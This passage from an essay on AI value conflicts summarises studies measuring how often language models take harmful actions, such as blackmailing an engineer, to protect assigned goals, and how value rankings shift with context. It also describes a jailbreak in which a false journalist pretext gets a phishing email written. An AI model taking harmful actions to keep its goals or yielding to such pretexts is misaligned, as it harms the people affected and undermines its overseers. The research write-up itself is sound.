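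A November 2026 study comes closest to the formula with two weights. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts, in which it had to do one of 18 harmful things or lose one of 14 goals. In separate questions, it compared goals only with other goals and harms only with other harms, which gave each goal a number for importance and each harm a number for severity. The researchers then predicted the model's choices with this formula:

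Preference for the harmful action = *c* + *g* × importance of the goal − *h* × severity of the harm

The formula explained 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts. It did almost as well for goals and harms that appeared in none of the conflicts used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone 30%. Giving every goal and harm its own effect, estimated from the conflicts, raised the figure to 81%, so the separate questions left a good deal of explainable variation out.

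The constants *c*, *g* and *h* came from actual conflicts. Comparing goals with goals and harms with harms can rank each list, but it can't show how important a goal must be to outweigh a given harm. Once some conflicts had set that exchange rate, it also applied to others. This suggests that a developer might need only a modest number of conflicts to set a priority, if the model already ranks the things at stake sensibly. But Jaipersaud and Creager studied one model's existing preferences and did not train it.

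### Different priorities in different settings

A model can extend a priority to new conflicts only if that priority stays reasonably stable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked ten basic human values in different settings. The models first filled in a standard psychological questionnaire, which asks about one value at a time. They then answered questions about concrete conflicts, such as whether a country should build a dam that would secure its power but damage its neighbours' rivers.

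The rankings changed in similar ways across models. In concrete conflicts, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and tradition rose in all ten models, power and conformity fell in nine, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) fell in eight. The rankings changed again when the prompt demanded an immediate choice and warned that delay would cause "systemic failure", with security rising in all ten models and tradition falling in nine. A questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do in a dilemma, which is another reason to doubt that single-value cases reveal priorities.

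A model can change its choice without changing its weights, however. Under the formula at the start of this section, a model with fixed weights would tell a small lie to prevent great distress but refuse to tell a large one to prevent slight distress. A warning of systemic failure puts more security at stake, so a model with fixed weights should give security more attention. To show that the weights had changed, researchers would have to hold the stakes constant and change only the wording or format.

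Jaipersaud and Creager set 94 of their conflicts in short stories. The model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in its own words, and 74% of the time when it had to call a software tool, though the goals and harms were the same. In a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts itself, it took the harmful action only 3% of the time. That doesn't mean it had become more principled, because in 84% of those runs it neither took the harmful action nor refused to.

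Models also change their priorities on request. When Zhang and colleagues told two of the models to put a particular value above all others, the models did so every time, even when the value was power or pleasure. This is useful to a novelist who wants a ruthless character, but Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* that attackers can exploit it too. Someone who wants a phishing email might claim to be a journalist exposing a company that dumps toxic waste, so that justice seems to outweigh caution. They suggest that models check such claims against trusted sources before acting on them.

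A network can represent a model's priorities, with an arrow from each value to the ones it outranks. The arrows can change with context, and they can form a loop, with honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty and loyalty above honesty. No single ranking fits a loop, so a model that had learned the first two priorities would get the third wrong by reasoning correctly from them.

### Conflicts without a right answer

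Tang and colleagues also argue that some conflicts have no correct answer for a model to learn. In one example, a city can afford either to modernize a hospital or to clean up a polluted river, and splitting the money would fund neither. Reasonable people who agree on all the facts may still choose differently. Asking more people would show how opinion divides, as it did when annotators disagreed about offensive tweets, but choosing the river would not be a mistake even if most people preferred the hospital.

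In such cases, accuracy on hard examples has no meaning until someone decides which answers are correct. The supervision gap recovered would then measure agreement with that person's priorities. Che and Wu avoid the problem by stating a priority and checking whether each response follows it. Tang and colleagues list other options for the model, such as declining to choose, presenting the arguments on each side, or letting users set their own priorities beforehand.

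Many conflicts are less open than that. Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't blackmail an engineer to protect its goal, so the difficulty is getting the model to act accordingly. There are also often more than two options. The model could tell the grieving friend that the father's characters are vivid and that the plot loses its way. If that reply rates 8 for honesty and 8 for kindness, it beats both the frank reply and the flattering one whenever *a*/*b* is between 1/6 and 5. Training that makes a model better at finding such replies would help even if the exact weights it gives to honesty and kindness remained unknown.
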